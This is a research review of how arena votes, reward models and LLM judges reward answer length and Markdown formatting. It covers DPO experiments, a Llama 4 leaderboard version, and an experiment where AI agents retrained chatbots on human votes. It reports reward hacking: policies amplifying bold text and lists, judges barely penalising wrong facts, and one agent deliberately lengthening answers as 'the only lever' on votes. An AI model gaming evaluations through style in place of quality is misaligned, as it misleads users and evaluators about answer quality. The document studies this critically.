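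In their first policy-training experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, and the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt became a pair for DPO. All four reward models, including the one trained without planted pairs, made the policy use more bold text and lists.

The next experiment began with a model that hardly used bold text, which makes growth easier to see. It compared offline DPO, where the model writes all of its training answers before training begins, with iterative DPO, where the model trains on a third of the prompts, writes new answers to the next third, and so on. It also included PPO, which is on-policy throughout. The table adds two models that other groups trained from the same starting point with their own reward models. The last column is AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate.

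| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| RLHFlow's iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% |
| OpenRLHF's PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% |

Offline and iterative DPO used the same prompts and the same number of reward model queries, but the model trained with iterative DPO produced over six times as much bold text. After its first round, which used a third of the data, it was already about as biased as the offline model was at the end of training, so the amount of training data doesn't explain the difference.

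A small preference for bold text grows partly because each round of training gives the reward model more bold answers to choose from. The reward model can only favour bold text that the policy has written. If 0.4% of answers contain bold text, fewer than one prompt in fifty would have a bold answer among its five. At 4%, nearly one in five would.

Another reason is that Zhang and colleagues reset the reference model after each round, so the penalty only discouraged movement away from the previous round's policy. With the same resets, each round in the worked example would multiply the odds of formatting by 7.4, raising its share from 30% to 76%, then 96%, then 99%.

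The clearest limit of the experiment is that Zhang and colleagues planted the bias in data labelled by GPT-4, so the results demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how much formatting real arena votes would produce. Evidence from two outside models makes this limit slightly less serious. Their reward models were trained on more preference data, with no planted pairs, and one of the two still put bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any of Zhang and colleagues' own models. The other used bold in only 7.9%, although it used lists the most. Ordinary preference data can evidently produce the same growth, but how much, and in which element, varies a lot between training set-ups.

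As formatting increased, so did win rates. Iterative DPO raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length but not for bold text or lists, from 10.2% to 33.1%. Scores changed much less on tests with right answers. The score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76.9% to 80.5%, while the score on a programming test fell from 63.4% to 62.8%. Some of the gain in win rate probably comes from the GPT-4 judge's preference for formatting, but the experiment can't separate that from better writing.

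### Do reward models exaggerate what people like?

A policy may format too much because the reward model overstated people's taste for formatting, or because optimisation amplified a preference that the reward model had captured accurately. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested the first possibility by giving the same controlled pairs to people and to models.

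The study looked at five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For length, lists and jargon, it used 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites avoids mistaking an effect of rewriting for an effect of the feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. The study tested four open reward models and three LLM judges.

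Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed more than half the time. People tended to dislike the five features slightly. The average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

Lists were the exception, because the reward models did not exaggerate people's preference for them. The models chose the version with a list about 90% of the time, and people chose it nearly as often. The models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs.

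Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 of the pairs used to train the reward models. When only one answer had a list, the annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The rise from 65.5% to 90% does not show that the reward model amplified this preference, because the training answers also differed in many other ways, and a worse answer with a list would often lose. In the controlled pairs only the list differed, so it determined nearly every choice, for people as well as models.

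If this result holds more generally, a developer could train a reward model that matches people's taste in lists and still get a policy that uses far too many. A 90% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.2, ten times the gap in the worked example. However, the result is based on 100 pairs, and unlike arena voters, the participants had to justify their choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues also didn't test bold text, which the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment favored most consistently.

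An exaggerated preference for formatting is easier to see when the better answer has plainer formatting. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, has an easy set in which the better answer is also more stylish and a hard set in which it is plainer. Shinoda and colleagues ran three reward models on it.

| Reward model | Better answer is more stylish | Better answer is plainer |
|---|---|---|
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | 86.7% | 45.7% |
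| FsfairX (7 billion) | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| INF (70 billion) | 92.8% | 52.4% |

All three reward models scored at about chance on the hard set. Shinoda and colleagues describe the largest as the best model on RewardBench, another test for reward models, so neither size nor a high benchmark score had solved the problem. People might also do badly on these pairs, as Wu and Aji's crowd workers did when long answers contained major errors. But a reward model that can't recognise a better answer in plain text will train the policy towards style whenever style and quality conflict. In September 2026, *Patterning in Practice* still described a preference for longer and more heavily formatted answers as a well-known bias of many reward models.

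### Where the preference sits inside a reward model

Recent work by Shinoda and colleagues looks for style in the reward model's internal activity instead of its scores. They counted the characters, paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold markers in each answer, measured the share of its words that also appear in the question, and looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell with these measures. The neurons that tracked them most closely were mainly in the early layers, which process the text before the model represents much of its meaning.

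To check that these neurons affect the score, the researchers fixed each one at its median value. This estimates what the reward would be if all answers looked equally long and had equal amounts of bold text. Altering these neurons, less than 2% of the total, changed the reward models' choices somewhat. But FsfairX's accuracy on the hard set of RM-Bench stayed at about 49%, so most of its preference for style must come from somewhere else.

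*SteerRM* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders, the tool Movva and colleagues used on pairs of answers, to the activity inside reward models. One feature responded to the double asterisks around bold text, whether the text was about a company's staff or a house for sale. Features of this kind appeared in early layers, and the same ones could be used across several reward models. This might help explain why the five models in Zhang and colleagues' test agreed about bold and little else, but it doesn't explain why the feature raises the score.

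Other studies make formatting look less central. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), the features associated with human preference included structured, analytical content, but also accuracy and attention to privacy and respect. *DSPA* (2026) found that the features most closely tied to preference mostly concerned conversational manner, such as tone, hedging and asking for clarification, and relatively few concerned lists or other structure. The descriptions of such features usually come from a language model and are approximate. Still, these results suggest that training may also be amplifying habits of tone, which are harder to count than Markdown.

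### When an LLM judge replaces the voters

Many of the labels in these experiments came from GPT-4. Using a model as the judge changes the preferences that the policy learns and may also make them more uniform. A 55% preference among voters can be an average of very different preferences, whereas a single judge applies much the same preferences to every pair. GPT-4 Turbo's 89.5% preference for bold corresponds to a reward gap of 2.1. Even with β at 1, ten times its value in the worked example, a gap that large would raise the share of formatted answers from 30% to 78.5%, compared with 34% for a 55% preference.

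LLM judges also differ from people in what they prefer. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured emoji and links, while Chatbot Arena voters did not. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, LLM judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The judges also differed from people more on length than on most other features.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied which qualities of an answer a judge's overall verdict reflects. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. They asked the judge for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on five criteria, then checked how closely each criterion followed the overall score across models. They averaged the results over four judges.

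| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The 0.999 correlation doesn't establish that style drove the judge's preferences. The same judge gave all of the verdicts together, so it may have decided which answer it liked and then praised that answer's style. "Style" here also means the judge's own opinion of the style, not a count of headers and bold text.

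Their second experiment is more informative because they changed the answers. They altered responses from the best-scoring model they had trained, making one type of change at a time, and had a judge score them again.

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

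The penalty for a wrong fact in every answer was about a fifth of the penalty for brevity. Some of the penalty for brevity may be fair, since an extremely compressed answer can be less useful even when it keeps the facts. The small penalty for errors is much harder to defend. Human voters may not do much better at penalizing errors, given how little the crowd in Wu and Aji's study cared about major mistakes.

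Feuer and colleagues also studied models that learn from a judge's labels. They fine-tuned a model on each of three instruction datasets, then trained each version with DPO on UltraFeedback, which uses ratings from GPT-4. They measured the score each version got from the judge on Arena-Hard-Auto and its average accuracy on tests of world knowledge.

| Instruction data | Judge's score before → after DPO | World knowledge before → after DPO |
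|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 |

The judge's score rose by half or more each time, while knowledge fell slightly. Safety improved by five points for the Magpie model, but by only about half a point for the other two. Feuer and colleagues didn't measure formatting in this experiment, so some of the higher scores could reflect more helpful answers. But GPT-4 models supplied both the training labels and the scores, so learning any quirk they shared would have raised the scores too.

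## What happens when models are trained on arena data or tuned for arena rank?

Models tend to do better with voters, or judges that stand in for voters, after developers train them on arena conversations or pick the versions that won most battles. Their answers often also change in length and formatting, but none of the three best-documented cases shows how much of the improvement came from style.

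One case is a fine-tuning experiment by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities. Another is a version of Meta's Llama 4 that ranked second on Chatbot Arena but wasn't the version Meta released. In the most recent case, AI agents trained chatbots, received people's votes on them and trained them again.

### Who gets the arena's data

Singh and colleagues studied about 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena. They began the study after noticing that one of these models, Aya Expanse, appeared in fewer battles than proprietary models.

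Part of the inequality comes from how often the arena shows each model. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka. Hosting also contributes, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt the arena sends there, while one whose model runs on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data involving it.

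Arena objected that an early version of the paper left out open-weight models, such as Llama and Gemma, which anyone can download. Arena put the share of open models at 40.9%. The published paper puts it at 38.6%, with 29.7% for open-weight models and the rest for fully open-source ones, so the two sides now roughly agree on the numbers. They still disagree about whether the distribution is fair. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that the biggest companies often have several of them.

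This inequality probably matters less for style than for other things, because most of the data a developer gets through its own servers consists of prompts without votes. Those prompts still help a developer prepare for the questions people will ask. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025, or 9% with close paraphrases included. They think developers are likely using the data to gain an advantage, but they are inferring this, because the companies' training records aren't public.

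### A fine-tuning test with arena conversations

To test how useful arena data is for training, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. Each version trained for 1,300 steps in batches of 128, or about 166,000 examples. The versions differed only in the share of examples that came from arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own instruction, maths, coding and multilingual data.

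The trained models were tested on Arena-Hard-Auto, also called ArenaHard, whose prompts come from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B. The models were also tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's abstract describes this increase from 23.5 to 49.9 as a relative gain of up to 112%. Singh and colleagues conclude that the benefit is specific to arena-style prompts. The MMLU scores are consistent with that, although they don't fall steadily as the share of arena data rises. They also don't measure style, because a multiple-choice test gives no credit for presentation.

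Arena replied that the experiment provides no evidence about Chatbot Arena itself, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an LLM judge, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with human-vote rankings. That is a good reason to use it to compare ordinary models, but it doesn't guarantee that a model trained on arena conversations will gain as much with human voters as it does with the GPT-4o judge.

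The model may have improved because it was trained on similar questions, because the arena examples contained better answers, or because it learned a style that GPT-4o rates highly. Style alone could produce a jump of this size. In Dubois and colleagues' experiment, asking GPT-4 Turbo for detail instead of brevity nearly tripled its win rate without any training. Singh and colleagues didn't separate style from the other explanations. Counting the tokens and Markdown in the three versions' answers would have been an easy first step.

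The training method also limits what we can learn about votes from the test. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers. Unlike DPO, it doesn't contrast a winning answer with a losing one, so the model could pick up the style of the examples but not learn directly what made voters prefer one answer to another.

### Picking the best of many versions

Developers can also adapt to voters without training on arena data, by testing several versions and keeping the one that wins most often. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena in the month before Llama 4 came out, and another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. Google had 10 private models in the first three months of 2025.

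"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticizes the practice of testing many versions of a model and publishing only the highest score, which will usually be too high because of luck. In its demonstration, two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B got ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B got 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

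Arena answered that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't really answer the complaint, because a developer that keeps the best of several scores benefits from noise.

A better objection concerns the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from testing several versions, and they report about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. By Arena's own calculation, testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and the advantage disappears as new votes come in after release.

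For style, luck matters much less than real differences between versions. If a version wins because voters like its formatting, new votes will confirm its score. Arena considers it good that testing helps developers find the version people prefer.

Suppose a developer tests 27 versions of a model, and the correlation between their scores and the length of their answers is 0.5. If scores and lengths follow a normal distribution, the best of 27 scores is on average about two standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring version's answers will then be about one standard deviation longer than the average version's. If the average length is 400 tokens and the standard deviation is 60, its answers will be about 460 tokens long, although the developer hasn't trained on votes or tried to make answers longer.

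The 0.5 is invented. Nobody outside these companies knows how much the private versions differed in style or whether the longer ones did better.

Selection has become easier since then. AutoEval, Arena's service that replaces voters with a reward model, can rank a new model in under an hour. Arena reports that AutoEval picks the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their true ratings are over 10 points apart. A developer could use it to screen many more versions. With 200 versions in the example above, the best score would be about 2.7 standard deviations above average, and the winner's answers would have about 480 tokens.

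In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena said it would state explicitly that all developers may test several versions. It also planned to mark a model's score as provisional if its developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, until the released model had 2,000 new votes. The new votes would help correct a score that was high by chance, but a model would still benefit from a style that voters prefer.

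### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025 and advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1,417, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score came from what Meta's announcement called an experimental chat version. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison at first assumed this version was the downloadable model, and later added a correction.

Meta described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality", according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report on Singh and colleagues' paper. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of its battles and added the downloadable version to the arena. That version ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025).

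In the published battles, the experimental version consistently wrote long, heavily formatted answers with a lot of emoji. The public version was more concise, according to Digital Watch in *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, and users soon noticed that it lacked the experimental version's expressive tone.

Style control, which adjusts for length and Markdown, lowered the experimental version from second to fifth. The released version's 32nd place is presumably a raw rank, since the adjusted ranking didn't become the default until the following month. The two versions of the model were therefore thirty places apart in the raw ranking, compared with the three places the experimental version lost under style control.

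The ranks don't establish that style explains a tenth of the gap, because many models have nearly the same score, as The Decoder noted about this ranking. Style control at the time also ignored emoji and tone, which were among the most obvious differences between the two versions. When LMArena controlled for sentiment too, the experimental version lost ground again. The adjustment also uses average coefficients for the whole arena, which may be too small for a model with an extreme style.

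Some of the gap may have nothing to do with style. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed early complaints about uneven quality on services that hadn't yet set up the released model properly. He also denied that Meta had trained on test sets. But the released Maverick scored 49 on an index of standard tests by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, one point below GPT-4o, so it wasn't a weak model. Testers also reported that it behaved differently from the arena version even with Meta's recommended system prompt.

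It is unclear how Meta made the experimental version. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), which collects Meta's public statements about these models, describes light supervised fine-tuning followed by online reinforcement learning and light DPO. Online reinforcement learning is on-policy, and on-policy training made bold text spread quickly in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. But Meta's statements don't establish that it used arena votes as a reward. Arena has confirmed that it helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, so Meta may have trained a model to please voters, picked one that happened to please them, or both.

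*Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* (heise online) points out that LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models. Meta had also labelled its entry "Experimental". LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025), and announced that it was updating its policies to keep evaluations fair and reproducible. It objected to the confusion about which model it had ranked and didn't criticise the long answers and emoji.

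Maverick is the clearest public example of a large company tuning a model for human preference and getting more of the features that voters tend to like. However, the evidence is only a comparison of two versions that differed in unknown ways, and Meta did not release the heavily styled one for download.

### Ten chatbots, before and after votes

The closest thing to a direct test is the RSI Arena experiment of autumn 2026, because the researchers published what each model received and how its answers changed. In the first stage, Huang and colleagues gave ten AI agents six days to turn NVIDIA's base model into an assistant without human help. All ten fine-tuned the model on public instruction data, and six also used public preference data such as UltraFeedback.

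People then compared the ten chatbots and NVIDIA's own assistant at an AI conference in San Francisco and online. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Haste is unlikely to explain this, because Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the person had enough time to read both answers. Voters also chose the on-topic answer in 100 of 102 test battles where the other was off-topic.

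But the 72% doesn't account for model strength. Chatbots that wrote longer answers also tended to have higher ratings after style control (rank correlation 0.72), so some of the longer answers won because a better model wrote them. The style coefficients in the table do account for model strength, and are shown for both rounds of voting with 95% intervals.

| Feature | First round | Second round | Interval, first round | Interval, second round |
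|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.169 | 0.394 | −0.036 to 0.370 | 0.242 to 0.559 |
| Lists | 0.294 | 0.222 | 0.118 to 0.485 | 0.065 to 0.366 |
| Headers | −0.007 | 0.117 | −0.190 to 0.174 | −0.016 to 0.252 |
| Bold | 0.223 | −0.007 | 0.030 to 0.445 | −0.162 to 0.164 |

In the second round, an answer one standard deviation longer had 48% higher odds of winning, or a 60% chance against an equally strong model. The coefficient for length more than doubled between rounds, and the one for bold text fell to zero, but the intervals overlap, so chance could explain both changes.

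Lists are the only formatting feature with a clearly positive coefficient both times. This is surprising because lists hardly mattered on Chatbot Arena or Compar:IA when the regression included length. The voters may have differed, since many were presumably AI researchers. The chatbots were also small models of very uneven quality, and a good list may have been a sign that the agent had trained its model properly.

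For the second stage, each agent received the 213 to 276 battles its chatbot had played, including the opponent's answers and the votes. It had three more days, about 500 hours of GPU time and $150 for its own model calls. Huang and colleagues didn't tell the agents about any patterns in the votes, so an agent had to discover the effect of length before it could exploit it.

Four agents trained on pairs of answers from their battles, with the voters' choice as the preferred answer. Another four used the preferred answers as examples to imitate. GPT-6 Astra studied its battles, wrote 76 corrected answers and trained on those. MiniMax M3.1 Flash didn't train on its battles.

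### Longer answers and higher ratings

People then voted on the new chatbots in a second arena. NVIDIA's assistant was in both arenas, so Huang and colleagues measured each chatbot's progress by the gap between its rating and NVIDIA's. With style control, eight of the ten chatbots narrowed the gap, and the median change across all ten was a narrowing of 28 points.

The next table gives the median length of each chatbot's answers in the two rounds and the change in its rating relative to NVIDIA's. A positive number means the chatbot gained on NVIDIA's.

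| Agent | Use of its battles | Median tokens | Raw change | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Examples | 61 → 508 | +305 | +172 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | None | 342 → 460 | +97 | +68 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Examples | 269 → 375 | +55 | +60 |
| Kimi K3 | Pairs | 394 → 468 | +15 | −13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Pairs | 358 → 382 | +48 | +45 |
| Step 5 Preview | Examples | 326 → 322 | +91 | +98 |
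| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Pairs | 335 → 322 | −1 | −14 |
| Grok 4.7 | Pairs | 454 → 401 | +7 | +10 |
| GLM-5.3 | Examples | 523 → 414 | −15 | +9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected answers | 519 → 305 | −72 | +6 |

Five chatbots wrote longer answers and five wrote shorter ones, though the small changes in length mean little because people asked different questions in the two rounds. The chatbots whose answers lengthened most tended to gain most in the raw ratings, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 between change in length and change in rating. With the adjusted ratings, the correlation falls to about 0.6, which is just short of statistical significance for ten models.

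One would expect this pattern if longer answers attract votes and style control removes part of the effect. The extra length wasn't necessarily padding, though, because an agent that stopped its chatbot from breaking off too early would have made the answers both longer and better.

DeepSeek's chatbot is the extreme case. Its median answer in the first round was about 45 words, and a fifth of its answers had fewer than 150 characters. DeepSeek added 60 copies of each winning answer from the chatbot's battles to its training data and adjusted its system prompt. The chatbot then gained 305 points on NVIDIA's chatbot in the raw ratings and 172 in the style-adjusted ratings, so the regression attributes about 130 points of the gain to style.

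Some of those 130 points may be deserved, because a 45-word answer often leaves out something the person needed. The chatbot's score on a programming test also rose from 14.9 to 26.9, so it didn't just become wordier. Across 12 benchmarks, though, it closed only another four percentage points of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's assistant.

By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's new chatbot gave answers about 40% shorter than those of its first, which it had described as often verbose. With style control, the chatbot stayed level with NVIDIA's assistant, but in the raw ratings its deficit grew from 21 points to 93.

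Huang and colleagues ran extra battles among the leading models, and NVIDIA's assistant won 39 of its 65 against Astra's chatbot, which won 18. Many of these battles used web search, so they don't match the ratings exactly. Still, a developer that looked only at raw results would probably conclude that shortening the answers had been a mistake, and might well lengthen them again.

Step 5 Preview's chatbot gained 98 points with style control and 91 without, while the median length of its answers hardly changed, which suggests that gains don't depend only on length. However, 24% of its answers in the first round had fewer than 150 characters, and the median could have stayed the same even if the second version gave fewer such answers.

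The raw score of Kimi K3's chatbot rose by 15 points and its style-adjusted score fell by 13 as its answers grew by 74 tokens. A gain from style alone would produce this pattern, but both changes are small enough to be noise.

Answers grew only slightly longer overall in this experiment. The middle of the ten median lengths rose from 350 tokens to about 390, and the range of medians narrowed from 61–523 to 305–508. The four agents that used preferred answers as examples fit this pattern especially well. A model that imitates winning answers should move towards their usual length, so a terse chatbot writes more and a long-winded one writes less. Optimising against a reward model has no such stopping point, and in earlier experiments that did this, length and bold text kept growing. Kimi, which used several rounds of on-policy DPO, produced one of the chatbots with longer answers, but a single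 run is weak evidence.

### What the agents decided to do

The agents' records show some of the reasoning behind these changes. Huang and colleagues report that one agent decided length was "the only lever" on votes, so it changed the system prompt and the training answers to make its chatbot write more. Another agent used a reward model to choose prompts and chatbot versions, even though its own measurements showed that the reward model agreed with the votes only about as well as length alone did.

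These two decisions are the most direct evidence in the three cases that votes can influence a model's style. The agents were trying to make their chatbots do well with people, and nobody told them to care about length, but the votes led at least one of them to favor longer answers. A human team with the same data and goal could easily come to the same conclusion.

The agents also made changes that had little to do with presentation. They tried to fix incomplete answers, needless refusals and repetition. Any of these fixes can make an answer longer, so a change in the length of a chatbot's answers doesn't show what caused it.

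### A comparison without votes

Huang and colleagues say their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. Between the two rounds, every agent got votes, but also three more days, more computing power and a chance to correct its earlier mistakes. No group got the extra time and resources without the votes.

MiniMax trained its chatbot on its own answers to public prompts and maths problems, not on the chatbot's battles. The chatbot's answers still grew from 342 to 460 tokens, and it gained 68 adjusted points, a larger gain than seven of the nine chatbots whose agents did train on their battles. It also became much more willing to help with harmful requests, and its score on a test of this rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Without knowing the training data, a reader could easily take these results as evidence that training on battles teaches a model to please voters at the expense of safety.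 However, the battles were in MiniMax's workspace and may have influenced its decisions, so its chatbot isn't a clean control.

The gains also call for caution because all ten are relative to NVIDIA's assistant, whose adjusted rating in the first round was very uncertain. If that rating was 28 points too high, the median gain disappears. The lowest-rated chatbots also improved most, which would happen to some extent by chance, because a very low score is often partly bad luck. These problems mainly affect the claim that feedback helped. They matter less for the connection between length and raw ratings, since an error in NVIDIA's rating would shift all ten chatbots equally.

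A better experiment would give several copies of the same chatbot the same extra training time. One group would get the real votes. Another would get the same battles with the votes shuffled, so the agents would see the same questions and answers but learn nothing about which answers people preferred. If the chatbots in the first group gave longer or more formatted answers than those in the second, the votes would be the cause. Each group would need several runs, because Huang and colleagues ran each agent only once and agents make quite different choices. It would also help to count lists and bold text in each chatbot's answers before and after training, since the published comparison of the two stages covers only length.

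No other published study appears to have trained a model on arena votes and measured its style before and after. The closest is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which trained reward models on preferences from annotators instead of arena visitors. It then used those reward models for online reinforcement learning, measured the length of the resulting models' answers, and counted their headers, bold markers and list items.

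The results differed a lot between reward models. The one trained on English preferences made answers much longer, well beyond the lengths in its own training data, and substantially increased every kind of Markdown. A baseline reward model led to moderate increases, while the multilingual one made answers slightly shorter. The multilingual model also did about equally well on the easy and normal parts of RM-Bench, which suggests that it gave less weight to formatting.

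## Do deployed assistants owe their formatting to arena votes?

Arena votes may have influenced how ChatGPT, Claude and other widely used assistants format their answers, but the evidence doesn't isolate their effect. Assistants seem to get most of their formatting habits after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Several of the things developers do after that stage could produce the same lists and bold text without arena votes. OpenAI has also announced shorter and plainer answers in ChatGPT during 2026, which arena voters tend not to reward.

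### Recognising a model by its formatting

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested how easily a classifier can tell which model wrote an answer. They collected 11,000 answers from each model, used 10,000 to train the classifier and tested it on the other 1,000. To test whether the classifier could identify the model from formatting alone, they replaced every word with "xxx" and kept only the bold, italics, headers, numbered lists, bullet points and code blocks.

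| Models | Accuracy with full text | Accuracy with formatting only | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chat services | 97.1% | 73.1% | 20% |
| Four instruction-tuned models | 96.3% | 77.7% | 25% |
| Base versions of those four | 87.3% | 38.5% | 25% |

The chat services were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The instruction-tuned models were small open ones such as Llama 3.1 8B, and their base versions had only been pretrained. Claude often used no headers or bold text, while ChatGPT often bolded the key point of each numbered item.

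Formatting is a strong clue to which tuned model wrote an answer but a weak clue to which base model did, so later training probably created most of the differences. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the tuned models answered questions from a set of chat dialogues, while the base models continued passages of web text. Web prose often needs no lists or headers, so the base models had less opportunity to show any formatting habits they had.

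Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B write essays on ten everyday topics. The base model used 28 formatting elements in 8,186 words, and the tuned model used only 5 in 9,241. Ten essays are a small sample, and the tuned model may have used less formatting only because essays don't need bullet points. But the result shows that later training can remove formatting as well as add it. It also suggests that some of the formatting habit comes from pretraining, which includes a lot of Markdown from sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow.

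*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at when these habits appear by comparing OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two open models whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. Many of the differences between the two became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning. Later stages, including DPO, made the models differ more in whether they used headers and less in how heavily they used lists.

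In these two models, part of the formatting appeared before preference training began. Votes could still have affected it by influencing which example answers the developers chose. Two models are too few to show how commercial assistants got their formatting.

A model's recognisable style doesn't show what caused it. Models with different styles may still have a common influence, although one might expect them to look more alike if every developer had trained on the same votes in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models can all score bold text highly but differ in how they score emoji and lists.

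### More formatting from 2024 to 2025

In a preliminary draft, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) compared Chatbot Arena conversations from the summer of 2024 with ones from April to July 2025 and found that nearly every kind of formatting had become more common.

| Average per answer | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 563 | 995 |
| Headers | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| Bold passages | 6.2 | 18.0 |
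| Bullet points | 5.0 | 14.5 |
| Numbered items | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Share of answers with a table | 2% | 10% |
| Share of answers with emoji | 2% | 15% |

Answers got longer, but that explains only part of the increase in bold text. Dividing the average number of bold passages by the average answer length gives about 11 per 1,000 tokens in 2024 and 18 in 2025.

Both the models and the questions changed between the two periods. Requests for writing fell from 23% to 14% of English battles, while requests for practical guidance rose from 10% to 19%. People asking for practical guidance probably get more bullet points than people asking for a poem, so the change in questions may account for some of the growth.

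Caoui also compared individual models while controlling for the topic and the time of the conversation. Google's and xAI's models wrote the longest answers, followed by OpenAI's, and Anthropic's were consistently shorter. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini put tables in about 30–40% of their answers, while Anthropic's models rarely used them. Newer models from OpenAI, Google and Meta also sounded more positive than older ones. The tone of Anthropic's models hardly changed.

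All these companies had models in the same arena, so the votes can't have determined a single style. They may have influenced some companies more than others. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google received the largest shares of arena data, and they reported more private test versions from Meta than from any other company. This would fit the trend in positive tone. But all three companies also run consumer products with enormous audiences, who may also like a cheerful assistant.

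### Did styles move towards what voters like?

Caoui used arena votes to estimate how much people value different kinds of answers, and concluded that the benefit to the average user rose by 38–54% between July 2024 and July 2025. Better model capabilities account for 61% of that rise, and changes in how the answers read and look account for the rest.

One would expect this if developers were optimising for arena voters, or for any other group with similar tastes, but the details fit less well. Emoji spread from 2% of answers to 15%, although LMArena estimated in April 2025 that they made practically no difference to votes. Length has by far the largest coefficient on Chatbot Arena, but answers less than doubled in length while bullet points and bold passages nearly tripled.

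That mismatch isn't conclusive, because training can greatly enlarge a small preference, and developers may look at raw win rates, where heavily formatted answers do better than the regression coefficients suggest. But the mismatch does mean that a developer who wanted only votes had little reason to add emoji.

### Measurements from 2026

Qiu and colleagues gave 18 models the same 279 open-ended questions, after removing any explicit requests about style or format, and collected at least 30 answers to each question from each model. In 8% of pairs of answers from the same model, one answer used a header and the other didn't, compared with 40% of pairs from different models. The rates were 7% and 24% for bold or italic text, and 7% and 16% for lists. So models still differ clearly in their formatting, though less in whether they use lists. Most of the 18 were fairly small open models, and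 the three from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek were lightweight versions, so flagship assistants may behave differently.

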